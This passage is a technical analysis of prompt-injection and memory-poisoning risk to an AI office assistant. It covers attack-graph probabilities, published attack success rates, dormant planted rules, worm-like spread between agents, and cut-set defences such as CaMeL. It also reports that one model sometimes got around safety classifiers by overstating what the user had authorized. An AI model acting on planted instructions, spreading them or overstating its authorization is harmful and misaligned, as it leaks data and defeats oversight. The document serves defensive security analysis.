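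$$P(\text{SENT}) = \big(1 - (1 - 0.6)^2\big) \times 0.5 = 0.42$$

This lies between the maximum of 0.3 and the 0.51 for fully independent routes, because both attacks fail whenever the shared steps fail.

The same graph can help an investigator reason backwards from a leak. Before the leak, the email had a 60% chance of having planted an instruction in the context. Given that the records left, Bayes' rule raises this to

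$$P(\text{email reached context} \mid \text{SENT}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.42} \approx 0.71$$

If the investigator then finds that the document's instruction was in the context, the probability for the email falls back to 0.6, because the document is enough to explain the leak.

These graphs need many probabilities. A node with ten incoming edges has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of parent states, each with its own probability, although analysts usually assume a simple AND or OR pattern so they don't have to estimate every one. Exact calculation can also become slow when many routes overlap, which is the subject of *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*. For AI agents, the larger difficulty is finding probabilities that apply to the system in question.

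### Repeated attempts

A success rate often describes a single attempt, but the outsider can send the office assistant as many emails as they like. If each attempt works with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest that testers run each case several times and count the case as a success for the attacker if any run succeeds.

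The formula can be badly wrong when targets differ. Suppose an attack works half the time against one company in ten and never against the others. The average success rate is still 5%, but after 20 attempts on each company, the attack will almost certainly have worked against every vulnerable one. About 10% of companies would then have suffered a leak, not the 64% the formula gives.

Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who finds out why the first ten emails failed may have a much better chance with the eleventh, so the success rate for a first attempt is too low to use for every attempt.

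### Current attack success rates

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, set a format that many tests still follow. An agent works on an ordinary task in a simulated environment, one of its tools returns text containing a planted instruction, and a program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Developers have since reported how the attack success rate grows with repeated attempts and varies with the kind of tool and the safeguards around the model.

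*Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (The Space Lab, 2026) reports how Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 performed in the security firm Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection. The test used 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. In the same comparison, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

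Attack success rates were much higher less than a year earlier. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

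These results make it possible to check the formula for independent attempts:

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| | | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

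The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but greatly overstates the result for a hundred, as one would expect if some scenarios are easy to attack and almost every attack fails in others.

Coding agents have become hard to hijack, even with adaptive attacks. Digital Applied (2026) reports success rates for these attacks of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, in tests with 200 attempts per scenario.

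Results for agents that use a web browser are less consistent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 3.7% against Opus 5 without additional safeguards and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. On Gray Swan's test, attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5 than against Sonnet 5, at 2.0% and 5.9% after 15 attempts. A company choosing between the two models would therefore need to know how its assistant reads outside text, as well as how each model performs on average.

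With safeguards turned on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an attacker might use, up to 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose scenarios at random, so this limit is only a guide.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 separate direct from indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. The indirect figures matter more for the office assistant because the outsider can't type requests to it.

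Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

These percentages describe what happens once somebody attacks. They are not the probability that a company will suffer a breach, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's. To work out that probability, a company also has to estimate how many people will attack, how often, and whether they will study its particular defences.

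### Checks that fail together

Suppose the company scans incoming mail for planted instructions and has another check review outgoing mail, and each misses 10% of attacks. The probability that both miss an attack is

$$P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

If the checks fail independently, this is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, it is $0.1 \times 1 = 10\%$, and the second check adds nothing. That could happen if both checks run on the same language model and the attacker finds a wording that makes the model give the wrong answer.

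If each email has a 1% chance of getting past both checks, an attacker who sends 100 independently varied emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

The safeguards around Opus 5 use two layers of this kind. One scans what the model reads for hidden instructions, and the other reviews risky actions before they run. According to The Decoder, an attacker has to beat both independently. Because the layers examine different things, they are less likely to share a weakness than two scanners reading the same email. Testers can measure whether the layers fail independently by counting how often the action check misses attacks that have already got past the scanner.

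A model's behaviour can also make the edges of a graph depend on each other. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The model was trying to finish the user's task, not help an attacker. But these cases suggest that an analyst shouldn't assume the step from CONTEXT to CALL is independent of the step from CALL to BROKER, because an assistant that has adopted a planted goal may also look for a way to get the email past the check.

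Correlation also matters across organizations. Matsuoka describes a company that runs the same agent on developers' laptops, in automated software builds and in cloud administration, so that one compromised component reaches them all. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of receiving a malicious plugin. The expected number of compromised agents is one whether or not their risks are linked, so a risk score based on the average would be the same in both cases. But the chance that all 100 are compromised together is practically zero if their risks are independent and 1% if they all install the same plugin, which could be far more damaging.

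### When is it safe to multiply?

Scores are useful in practice because a company with twenty possible attack paths and money to block three has to rank them somehow, and a rough calculation at least makes the assumptions explicit. A ranking can also be right when the individual probabilities are wrong. For example, the routes from MAIL and DOC share every edge after CONTEXT, so the probabilities on those edges cancel out when the company compares the two routes. If a planted email is ten times as likely as a planted document to enter the context, it is also ten times as likely to cause the leak, provided the model is equally likely to follow instructions in either.

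Matsuoka's objection that the studies aren't comparable still applies to scores built from published success rates. Two results in his paper show how much this can matter. AgentPoison, an attack that plants malicious examples in an agent's memory or document collection, succeeded more than 80% of the time on average against a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent. In a US government evaluation of models from 2025, which used AgentDojo's format, DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to send out credentials after reading planted instructions 37% of the time, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations.

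Multiplying these figures to estimate the risk from a poisoned document gives about 3% with the 4% rate and 30% with the 37% rate, but neither estimate describes an attack that anyone has tested. The calculation may also count the same decision twice, because AgentPoison's success rate can already include the agent's harmful response to the planted text. The government evaluation counted attempts that the tools then blocked, so its rates stop at CALL and leave out the check on outgoing mail.

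Baek and colleagues found a similar problem across agent security research. They examined 22 experimental studies with public materials and 11 benchmarks, and concluded that differing metrics and a lack of adaptive testing limit how far the results can be compared.

Multiplication itself is sound if all the numbers come from the same system and each rate is measured among cases where the previous step succeeded:

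$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{SENT}) = {} & P(\text{CONTEXT}) \times P(\text{CALL} \mid \text{CONTEXT}) \\
& \times P(\text{BROKER} \mid \text{CALL}) \times P(\text{SENT} \mid \text{BROKER})
\end{aligned}$$

This formula doesn't assume independence. An engineer could estimate its terms by testing the office assistant with planted emails and recording how far each attack gets. The estimates would apply only to the attacks tested, and the engineer would have to repeat the test after changing the model or its safeguards.

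If the company knows how often each part fails but not how the failures are related, it can still calculate upper and lower limits on the combined risk. If two routes each succeed 30% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is between 30% and 60%. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, between 0% and 10% of attacks will get past both. These ranges are wide, but the company could reasonably plan for the worse end, especially against an attacker who looks for emails that defeat both checks.

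### Evidence for a whole path

Matsuoka grades the evidence for each edge instead of assigning the edge a probability. Level A means a controlled experiment, level B a demonstration on a real system or released product, level C a confirmed incident or malicious product in actual use, and level D a hypothesis without a reproducible observation. The levels classify the kind of evidence and don't measure how likely an attack is.

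Under his rule for combining evidence, a complete path reaches level C only if a real case passes through all its defining steps, with enough evidence to tell whether the model, the text it read or ordinary malicious code caused the harm. Separate evidence for every edge isn't enough, even if it includes several partial incidents at level C.

The Amazon Q incident of July 2025 shows why the last step needs its own evidence. An attacker used a token with excessive permissions to put an instruction into an official release of Amazon's programming assistant. The instruction told the agent to delete local files and cloud resources, but a syntax error prevented it from running. The incident is therefore strong evidence that an attacker can distribute such an instruction through a trusted channel, but not that the agent would have followed it.

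The closest precedent for the office assistant is the attack on Copilot. Matsuoka grades it as level B because it worked on a production service but had no known victims. The attack followed a complete path from a stranger's email to leaked data. However, the data left through an image link, so the attack doesn't show that anyone could get customer records past the office assistant's check on outgoing mail. The company would have to test that edge on its own system.

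An unobserved path can still be dangerous under the rule. In Matsuoka's main scenario, many agents carry a hidden instruction until a later message activates it and makes them destroy data. He found no public record of a complete attack of this kind in evidence up to August 5, 2026, but considers it technically credible because researchers or real incidents have demonstrated its parts.

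## How attacks spread through memory and between agents

Dehghantanha and Homayoun don't allow loops in a causal threat graph, so an analyst has to draw a separate copy of the context for each step of a task. The office assistant's notes add a longer loop, because what it reads in one session affects the notes it reads in the next.

### Numbering the sessions

Labeling each node with its session number removes this loop. Suppose a stranger claims in an email on Monday that company policy requires a copy of every client record to go to an outside archive address. The assistant leaks nothing that day, but it saves the "policy" in its notes. On Thursday, an employee asks it to send a client's record to that client. The assistant reads its notes and also sends a copy to the archive address.

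```
Monday     MAIL1 --> CONTEXT1 --> NOTE1
                                    |
                                    v
Thursday                        CONTEXT2 --> CALL2 --> BROKER2 --> SENT2

^

|

FILE2
```

In this drawing, CONTEXT means only that the malicious instruction is in the model's context, so the customer file joins at CALL. For any session $t$, the two nodes that used to form the loop have these equations:

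$$\begin{aligned}
\text{CONTEXT}_t &= (r_t \land \text{MAIL}_t) \lor (q_t \land \text{NOTE}_{t-1}) \\
\text{NOTE}_t &= (w_t \land \text{CONTEXT}_t) \lor (k_t \land \text{NOTE}_{t-1})
\end{aligned}$$

Here $r_t$ means that the assistant reads the email, $q_t$ that it retrieves the old note, $w_t$ that it writes the instruction down, and $k_t$ that it keeps the old note. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) indexes an agent's memory in the same way. The analyst rarely needs to draw more than two sessions, because the pattern repeats.

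If an employee deletes the email on Tuesday, NOTE1 remains. The drawing also shows a gap in the defence of withdrawing access to the customer file once the assistant has read an outsider's email. Thursday's task has a fresh context and no outside email, so the software has restored access when the assistant reads the stranger's instruction in the note. To close the gap, the software would have to record that the note came from an outsider's email and withdraw access whenever the assistant reads it.

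### Planting a rule and activating it later

The note could also lie dormant until a particular event. Matsuoka describes attacks in two stages, where one text plants a rule in an agent's stored state and a later text activates it. Suppose the planted rule tells the office assistant to send the customer file to the archive address whenever somebody mentions the annual audit. If all the other steps work, then

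$$\text{CALL}_t = \text{NOTE}_{t-1} \land \text{TRIGGER}_t \land \text{FILE}_t$$

Weeks later, an ordinary email from the company's real auditor triggers the rule, and the file is sent out. The person who activates a planted rule may not know it exists and may never have met the person who planted it. Someone else could also discover the trigger and use it deliberately, so Matsuoka advises against relying on its secrecy.

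This makes the leak harder to investigate. If an engineer reruns the assistant without the auditor's email, the leak disappears, which makes the auditor look responsible. The engineer has to repeat the test without the note, and then needs logs from weeks earlier to trace the note's source.

It may be easier to catch the rule when the assistant first writes it down. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests a lightweight classifier at that stage. The classifier flagged all 104 poisoned memory lists and none of 104 ordinary ones, but it flagged all 24 lists containing legitimate instructions, such as a user's wish to confirm the total before every order. False alarms fell to four when the classifier instead checked whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. False beliefs without instructions were harder to catch. The original version missed four out of five, so a note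 that gave the wrong address for a client might get through.

Recovery is harder too. Replacing the model doesn't remove the note, and restoring the notes from a backup may bring it back. Matsuoka recommends that a company first revoke its agents' credentials, cut their outside connections and stop them from synchronizing with one another, which helps even if nobody has found the rule yet. The company can then rebuild the memory, document index and startup files from records of known origin, and restore the agents' access gradually.

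### Experiments on poisoned memory

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes "sleeper memory poisoning", in which an attacker gets an agent to store a false memory that it later uses. According to Matsuoka, one model stored the false memory up to 99.8% of the time. When agents retrieved the memory in a later session, they took the action the attacker intended in 60–89% of tests.

Some earlier attacks were less practical. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which wouldn't work on a memory system that removes duplicates. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, and added malicious text to only one tool result in each, usually in the first session. The agent then carried on with its ordinary tasks, starting each one with a fresh context and whatever its memory system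 retrieved.

The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, on sequences that stayed within one kind of work. Another model had repeatedly revised the malicious text to suit each system.

| Memory system | Poison stored | Poison retrieved, share of later tasks | Attack succeeded, share of later tasks | Attack succeeded at least once, share of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
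| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Graphiti always stored some form of the poison but retrieved it much less often than the others did. It keeps a record of the session but returns only facts about how things are related, which can leave out the instruction. In the office assistant's graph, this would weaken the edge from NOTE to the next CONTEXT.

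Graphiti's results also show why a test should continue past the first session. The attack succeeded immediately in only 4% of sequences but succeeded later in 30%.

The poison can also multiply within one agent's memory, because an agent that retrieves a malicious note and acts on it may write a new note about what it did. With A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one of these later copies, up from 40% before the researchers optimized the text. The copies follow the path NOTE1 → CONTEXT2 → NOTE2, so deleting Monday's note isn't enough if the assistant has used it since.

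The attack weakened when Yang and colleagues gave each agent about 50 harmless conversations before a sequence of mixed tasks. It then succeeded in at most 5% of later tasks, and never with Letta, but with Memora it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. This setting is closer to an assistant that a company has used for months, though a real attacker could plant more than one text.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing and retrieving memories more aggressively helps agents with long tasks but also makes them easier to poison.

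### Three ways to reach many agents

A poisoned note in one agent's private memory is a local problem. In Matsuoka's main scenario, a later message makes many agents destroy data, which requires the same hidden rule to reach a whole population of agents. He calls this scenario "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns soldiers with concealed implants against their commanders.

Six conditions must hold whichever way the rule spreads. The rule must be present ($I$), survive until needed ($D$) and meet its trigger ($T$). The agent must have the authority to act ($A$) and a valuable target within reach ($W$), and containment and recovery must fail ($U$). Let $C$ stand for all six together. There are then three routes to a large population:

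- **Tainted release:** a model, plugin or other component already contains the rule when companies install it, and a later broadcast activates it. This requires $C \land R_I \land R_T$.
- **Later seeding:** clean agents pick up the rule from shared memory, configuration files or documents, and a broadcast activates it. This requires $C \land R_S \land R_T$.
- **Agent-to-agent copying:** an infected agent passes the rule or its trigger to others. This requires $C \land R_P$.

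Each $R$ means that the release, seeding, trigger or copying reaches enough agents to cause the large-scale harm. A company that inspects every release is still exposed to seeding and copying, so its defences have to cover the routes together.

Matsuoka found no complete case of the scenario in the real world up to August 5, 2026, but real attacks have included parts of it. In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through 796 software packages and stole credentials. It could also erase a user's files if its other functions failed. In May 2026, a related worm added itself to Claude Code's startup settings so that it ran again when a session began. Both worms spread as ordinary code and didn't need to influence a model.

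### Experiments on spread between agents

Attacks can also spread through what models read and write. *AgentWorm* (2026) tests one on OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework. A single message makes an agent write malicious instructions into its startup file, carry them out after a restart, and pass them to other agents. Matsuoka reports that the full attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. If a filter blocked the harmful command, the agent could still infect others, but a threat graph that ended at that command would show the attack as stopped.

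In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) study ideas and instructions that spread when one agent persuades another. In one experiment, the researchers infected one of six agents working on a shared coding project. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

In another experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so the attack could persist only in their files. An infected agent passed on instructions for a concrete action, such as running an unknown install script, in 55% of meetings if it had saved them in the file that supplies its standing instructions. If it had saved them elsewhere, the rate was 17%, mostly because it didn't try to share them. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an attack with infection probability $p$ tends to grow if each infected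 agent meets more than $1/p$ others, so at 55%, meeting two others would be enough.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them, even when researchers tried to develop attacks that would overcome the warning. Warnings helped much less in *AgentWorm*, where the most specific one reduced the attack success rate only from 65% to 37%. This may be because *AgentWorm* attacks also arrive through links and installable skills. A sandbox that kept agents from changing their startup files stopped every full attack in *AgentWorm*.

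The setup in *Share-Borne AI Virus* is the closest to the office assistant's because its agents can't contact one another. Each serves one person and has a private memory. The attack spreads when an infected assistant writes a document and another person's assistant reads it. In the main version, the attack also makes the assistant send each new document to the attacker's web service, which inserts an intact copy of the malicious text. The office assistant has no tool for sending documents there, and the attack is weaker without the service. When it was tested that way, infected assistants left the malicious text out of 32% of their documents at the first step and about 65% at the next two.

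The researchers ran the main version in 36 simulated workplaces and social settings with up to 12 assistants each, starting with one poisoned document. The attacker's goal, usually a false belief or harmless preference, entered the memories of 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the goal directly threatened security, the shares fell to 27% and 91%.

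Resistant models mainly made the attack more expensive to develop. The researchers needed 109 trial runs and $1.71 in model fees to find an attack that worked on GPT-OSS-120B, and 4,002 runs and $199 to find one for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped searching for one against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, when about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second assistant.

There is little evidence that attacks spread this way outside experiments. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts, none very successful.

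### The reproduction matrix

An infection tends to grow if each infected agent causes more than one new infection on average. But agents differ, and a single average can leave out how they infect one another.

Matsuoka therefore uses a reproduction matrix $B$. Its entry $B_{ij}$ is the expected number of agents of class $j$ that one infected agent of class $i$ durably infects before somebody removes it. His example has networked agents, which can send messages and write to shared storage, and more isolated agents, which still read some of what the networked ones produce. He invented the numbers to illustrate the method, and they don't describe any real system:

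$$B = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first row, an infected networked agent infects an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. The second row gives the corresponding averages for an infected isolated agent.

Infections that would die out within either class of agents can grow when the classes infect each other. If networked agents could infect only one another, 100 infections would lead to 75, then about 56, and eventually none. Infections confined to isolated agents would also die out, with each generation 0.45 times the size of the last. With infection between classes, 100 infected networked agents lead to 115 new infections in the next generation, then 126, then 138.

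The growth factor soon settles at about 1.092. This is the spectral radius of the matrix, written $\rho(B)$, which for two classes is

$$\rho(B) = \frac{a + d + \sqrt{(a-d)^2 + 4bc}}{2} = \frac{1.20 + \sqrt{0.97}}{2} \approx 1.092$$

An infection tends to grow if $\rho(B)$ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. To see when feedback between the classes is enough to cross that threshold, follow one infected networked agent around the loop, with $a$ and $d$ both below 1:

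1. Counting itself and everyone infected through networked agents alone, it accounts for $1 + a + a^2 + \dots = 1/(1-a)$ networked agents. Here that is 4.
2. Each of them infects $b$ isolated agents, which makes $4 \times 0.40 = 1.6$.
3. Each of those starts a chain of $1/(1-d)$ isolated agents, for a total of about 2.9.
4. Each of these infects $c$ networked agents, which brings $2.9 \times 0.55 \approx 1.6$ infections back to the first class.

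One infection has become 1.6 by the end of the loop, so the outbreak grows. In general, it grows when

$$\frac{bc}{(1-a)(1-d)} > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad bc > (1-a)(1-d)$$

In the example, $bc = 0.22$ and $(1-a)(1-d) = 0.1375$.

Matsuoka then supposes that the company isolates messages, quarantines imported files, prevents agents from changing their stored state, and removes infected agents sooner. With new invented values, $a = 0.35$, $b = 0.08$, $c = 0.10$ and $d = 0.12$, the spectral radius falls to 0.381. The company doesn't have to reduce every entry. In the original example, blocking only the route from isolated agents back to networked ones would make $c = 0$ and lower the spectral radius to 0.75.

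### What the branching model leaves out

The threshold comes from a branching model, which assumes that infections are independent and that there are always plenty of uninfected agents. It also counts only infections that pass from one agent to another. If 100 agents install the same tainted plugin and never communicate, every entry in the matrix is 0, yet all 100 are compromised. A broadcast message could then activate the rule in all of them at once. For this reason, Matsuoka treats releases and broadcasts as events outside the matrix.

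Real populations are also limited. *Share-Borne AI Virus* includes larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents. Assistants infected in the first 15 time steps went on to infect between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. For those infected in the next 15 steps, the average fell below 1 with every model because fewer uninfected assistants remained. By then the attack had spread widely, and it eventually reached 60–100% of the assistants.

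Individual assistants also varied widely around these averages. About 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the infections that the researchers could trace. An outbreak can therefore die out by chance even if the average is above 1, although *AgentWorm* says that any value above 1 guarantees an outbreak. Because the spread is uneven, screening the most widely read documents could prevent many infections.

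Agents can catch the same infection again after a clean-up. *AgentWorm* models this by returning a share $\gamma$ of infected agents to the uninfected group in each round. The infected share of the population then settles at

$$1 - \frac{\gamma_c}{\beta_c}$$

where $\beta_c$ and $\gamma_c$ are the continuous rates of infection and clean-up. If each agent contacts five others per round and $\gamma$ is 5%, infection is 21 to 32 times as fast as clean-up, which leaves at least 95% of agents infected. But these contact and clean-up rates are assumptions. If operators cleaned up half the infected agents in each round, the lower estimate would fall to about 36%.

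Infected documents also remain in circulation after a clean-up, so an assistant whose memory has been reset can read one again. In one simulation, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. An analyst could represent this by adding documents to the matrix as a separate class.

The malicious text may also change as it spreads. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, a message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of Linux servers. The agents were still passing on a message, so counting infections would not have shown that the original idea had disappeared.

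## Choosing defences by cut sets and proving that they hold

Once a company has drawn the graph of its office assistant, it has to decide which edges to block. Blocking one attack path achieves little if the attacker can take another, so the company needs defences that together block every path.

### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a set of edges or conditions whose removal blocks every attack path. It is minimal if restoring any one member would reopen a path. A minimal cut set isn't necessarily the smallest or the cheapest to implement.

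The office assistant's cut sets follow from the equations for its graph. Suppose the outsider's email and the partner's document both contain malicious instructions. With the edges numbered as before, the customer records leave the company if

$$\text{SENT} = \big(e_1 \lor (e_2 \land e_3)\big) \land e_4 \land e_5 \land e_6 \land e_7$$

This is equivalent to

$$\text{SENT} = (e_1 \lor e_2) \land (e_1 \lor e_3) \land e_4 \land e_5 \land e_6 \land e_7$$

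The attack needs every bracket and every single term to be true. Making any one of them false stops it, so each is a minimal cut set:

- CONTEXT→CALL
- CALL→BROKER
- BROKER→SENT
- MAIL→CONTEXT together with DOC→INDEX
- MAIL→CONTEXT together with INDEX→CONTEXT
- FILE→CONTEXT

Cutting FILE→CONTEXT keeps the customer records inside the company, but it leaves a path from the attacker's text to outgoing mail. The attacker could still make the assistant send a client a false invoice from a genuine company address. The other five cut sets prevent both the leak and the false invoice.

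Adding a tool can make a cut set incomplete. If a developer adds a web request tool, as in the earlier example, cutting CALL→BROKER stops the leak only if the company also cuts the edge from CALL to the new tool.

### Cut sets for a whole population of agents

Matsuoka uses the same method for his scenario in which a hidden rule makes many agents destroy data. The rule can reach them through a tainted release, later seeding or copying between agents. With $C = I \land D \land T \land A \land W \land U$ for the six conditions that all three routes share, the event is

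$$\Omega = C \land \big((R_I \land R_T) \lor (R_S \land R_T) \lor R_P\big)$$

where $R_I$, $R_S$, $R_T$ and $R_P$ mean that the release, the seeding, the trigger and the copying reach enough agents. His proposition gives the minimal cut sets as

- any one of $I$, $D$, $T$, $A$, $W$ and $U$;
- $\{R_T, R_P\}$;
- $\{R_I, R_S, R_P\}$.

Rearranging the formula as before shows why:

$$\Omega = C \land (R_T \lor R_P) \land (R_I \lor R_S \lor R_P)$$

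Copying appears in both brackets because it needs neither a tainted release nor a broadcast trigger. A company that can't block any of the six shared conditions must therefore stop agents from infecting one another. It must also block either the broadcast trigger or both of the other ways to plant the rule.

A reliable authorization check outside the model makes $A$ false and covers all three routes. Protected offline backups make $U$ false by keeping the first deletion from becoming a lasting loss across the population, but they don't undo the deletion itself.

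Matsuoka compares four deployments, any of which could contain the same hidden rule.

| Deployment | Setup | Routes still open | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local chat model | No tools, credentials, network access or lasting memory | None | Misleading text, or a leak that a user carries out |
| Isolated agent | Sandboxed workspace, fixed startup files, no outside connections, a snapshot to restore | None to a whole population | Lost files in the workspace until the company restores them |
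| Connected fleet | Shared memory and messages, broad permissions, common credentials, no separate backups | All three | Many agents destroy data and reinfect one another |
| Hardened fleet | Signed releases, checks on messages and memory writes, few permissions, unalterable backups | None | One agent misbehaves without large-scale harm |

In the hardened fleet, software outside the model blocks each route in at least two places.

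### Enforceable and probabilistic cuts

Not every cut in the graph can be made in practice. Matsuoka points out that removing the hidden rule, its persistence or its trigger requires somebody to recognize malicious content or know where it came from. Software can limit an agent's authority, its reach and the damage to backups without understanding any text. A list of permissions that the model interprets doesn't count as such a limit, because an attacker can get around it by misleading the model.

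The office assistant's cuts differ in the same way, and each has a cost.

| Cut | What it relies on | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| CONTEXT→CALL: train the model to resist planted instructions | The model recognizing an attack | Small, apart from some refused legitimate instructions |
| CALL→BROKER: reject customer records addressed to unapproved recipients | Software that can identify a customer record | Employees must get new recipients approved |
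| BROKER→SENT: hold each email for approval | A person reading carefully | A delay for every email |
| MAIL→CONTEXT and INDEX→CONTEXT: admit only known senders and reviewed documents | Software, and whoever reviews the documents | No summaries of strangers' mail, and a wait for new price lists |
| FILE→CONTEXT: release only the records a task needs | Something that works out what the task needs | Little for simple requests, more for tasks across many clients |

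Training the model costs the least, but it only makes an attack less likely to succeed, and the outsider can keep sending emails. It is worth using in addition to an enforceable cut.

The check on outgoing mail seems to be the best compromise, but it can turn into a probabilistic cut. If the program searches for account numbers, the assistant could spell them out in words or encode them in an innocent-looking sentence. A stronger check would track where the text came from and restrict anything derived from the customer file, however the assistant words it.

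The company could also apply some cuts only when they are needed. For example, its software could withdraw access to the customer file once the assistant has read a stranger's email. This would block much less work than a permanent cut, but an employee still couldn't have the assistant check the partner's price list and write to a client about a renewal, because that request needs both outside text and a customer record.

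*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who openly accept this kind of trade-off. Their designs prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

### What a proof has to show

A test can show only that a cut stopped the attacks someone tried. Proving that the cut holds against every text an attacker could write requires stating exactly what the attacker must not be able to change.

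The classical statement is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Let $P(t, u)$ be what the agent does with trusted inputs $t$ and untrusted inputs $u$, and let $\text{prot}$ pick out the behaviour to protect, such as the emails it sends. Untrusted data cannot interfere with that behaviour if

$$\text{prot}(P(t, u)) = \text{prot}(P(t, u')) \quad \text{for all } t, u, u'$$

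This definition requires the office assistant to send exactly the same emails whatever the outsider writes. A similar definition for secrecy requires that what the outsider receives doesn't depend on the contents of the customer file. Both definitions compare pairs of runs, so a log of one run isn't enough to check either.

Security researchers have also long specified the attacker exactly. In 1983, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who can read, intercept and create messages on a network, but can't break the encryption or guess the keys. A proof that a protocol is secure against this attacker covers every sequence of messages the attacker's powers allow, including sequences nobody has tried.

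Nobody has a comparable account of which texts will mislead a language model. Proofs about agents therefore assume little or nothing about how well the model behaves, and rely on the software around it.

Full noninterference would make many agents useless. Suppose the company wants the office assistant to answer meeting requests from strangers with an employee's free times. A stranger's email then affects outgoing mail, and the reply reveals private calendar data. The company intends both, so a practical definition has to allow some influence and some disclosure.

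### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL in 2025. It separates the choice of actions from untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

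For the renewal request, the program might look like this:

```
client = open_record("Harper Ltd")
prices = search_index("partner price list")
price  = quarantined("Find the renewal price", prices)
send_email(client.address, "Your renewal price is " + price)
```

If the price list contains an instruction to send out the whole customer file, only the quarantined model reads that instruction. The instruction can't add a line to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anything opened the price list.

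The instruction could still change the price. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy and allows or denies the call. The company's policy might permit text from the partner in the body of an email but not in the recipient's address.

Because the plan is a program, other software can inspect it before anything runs. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite set of states and checks that every possible path obeys rules such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets that path as feedback and can repair the plan.

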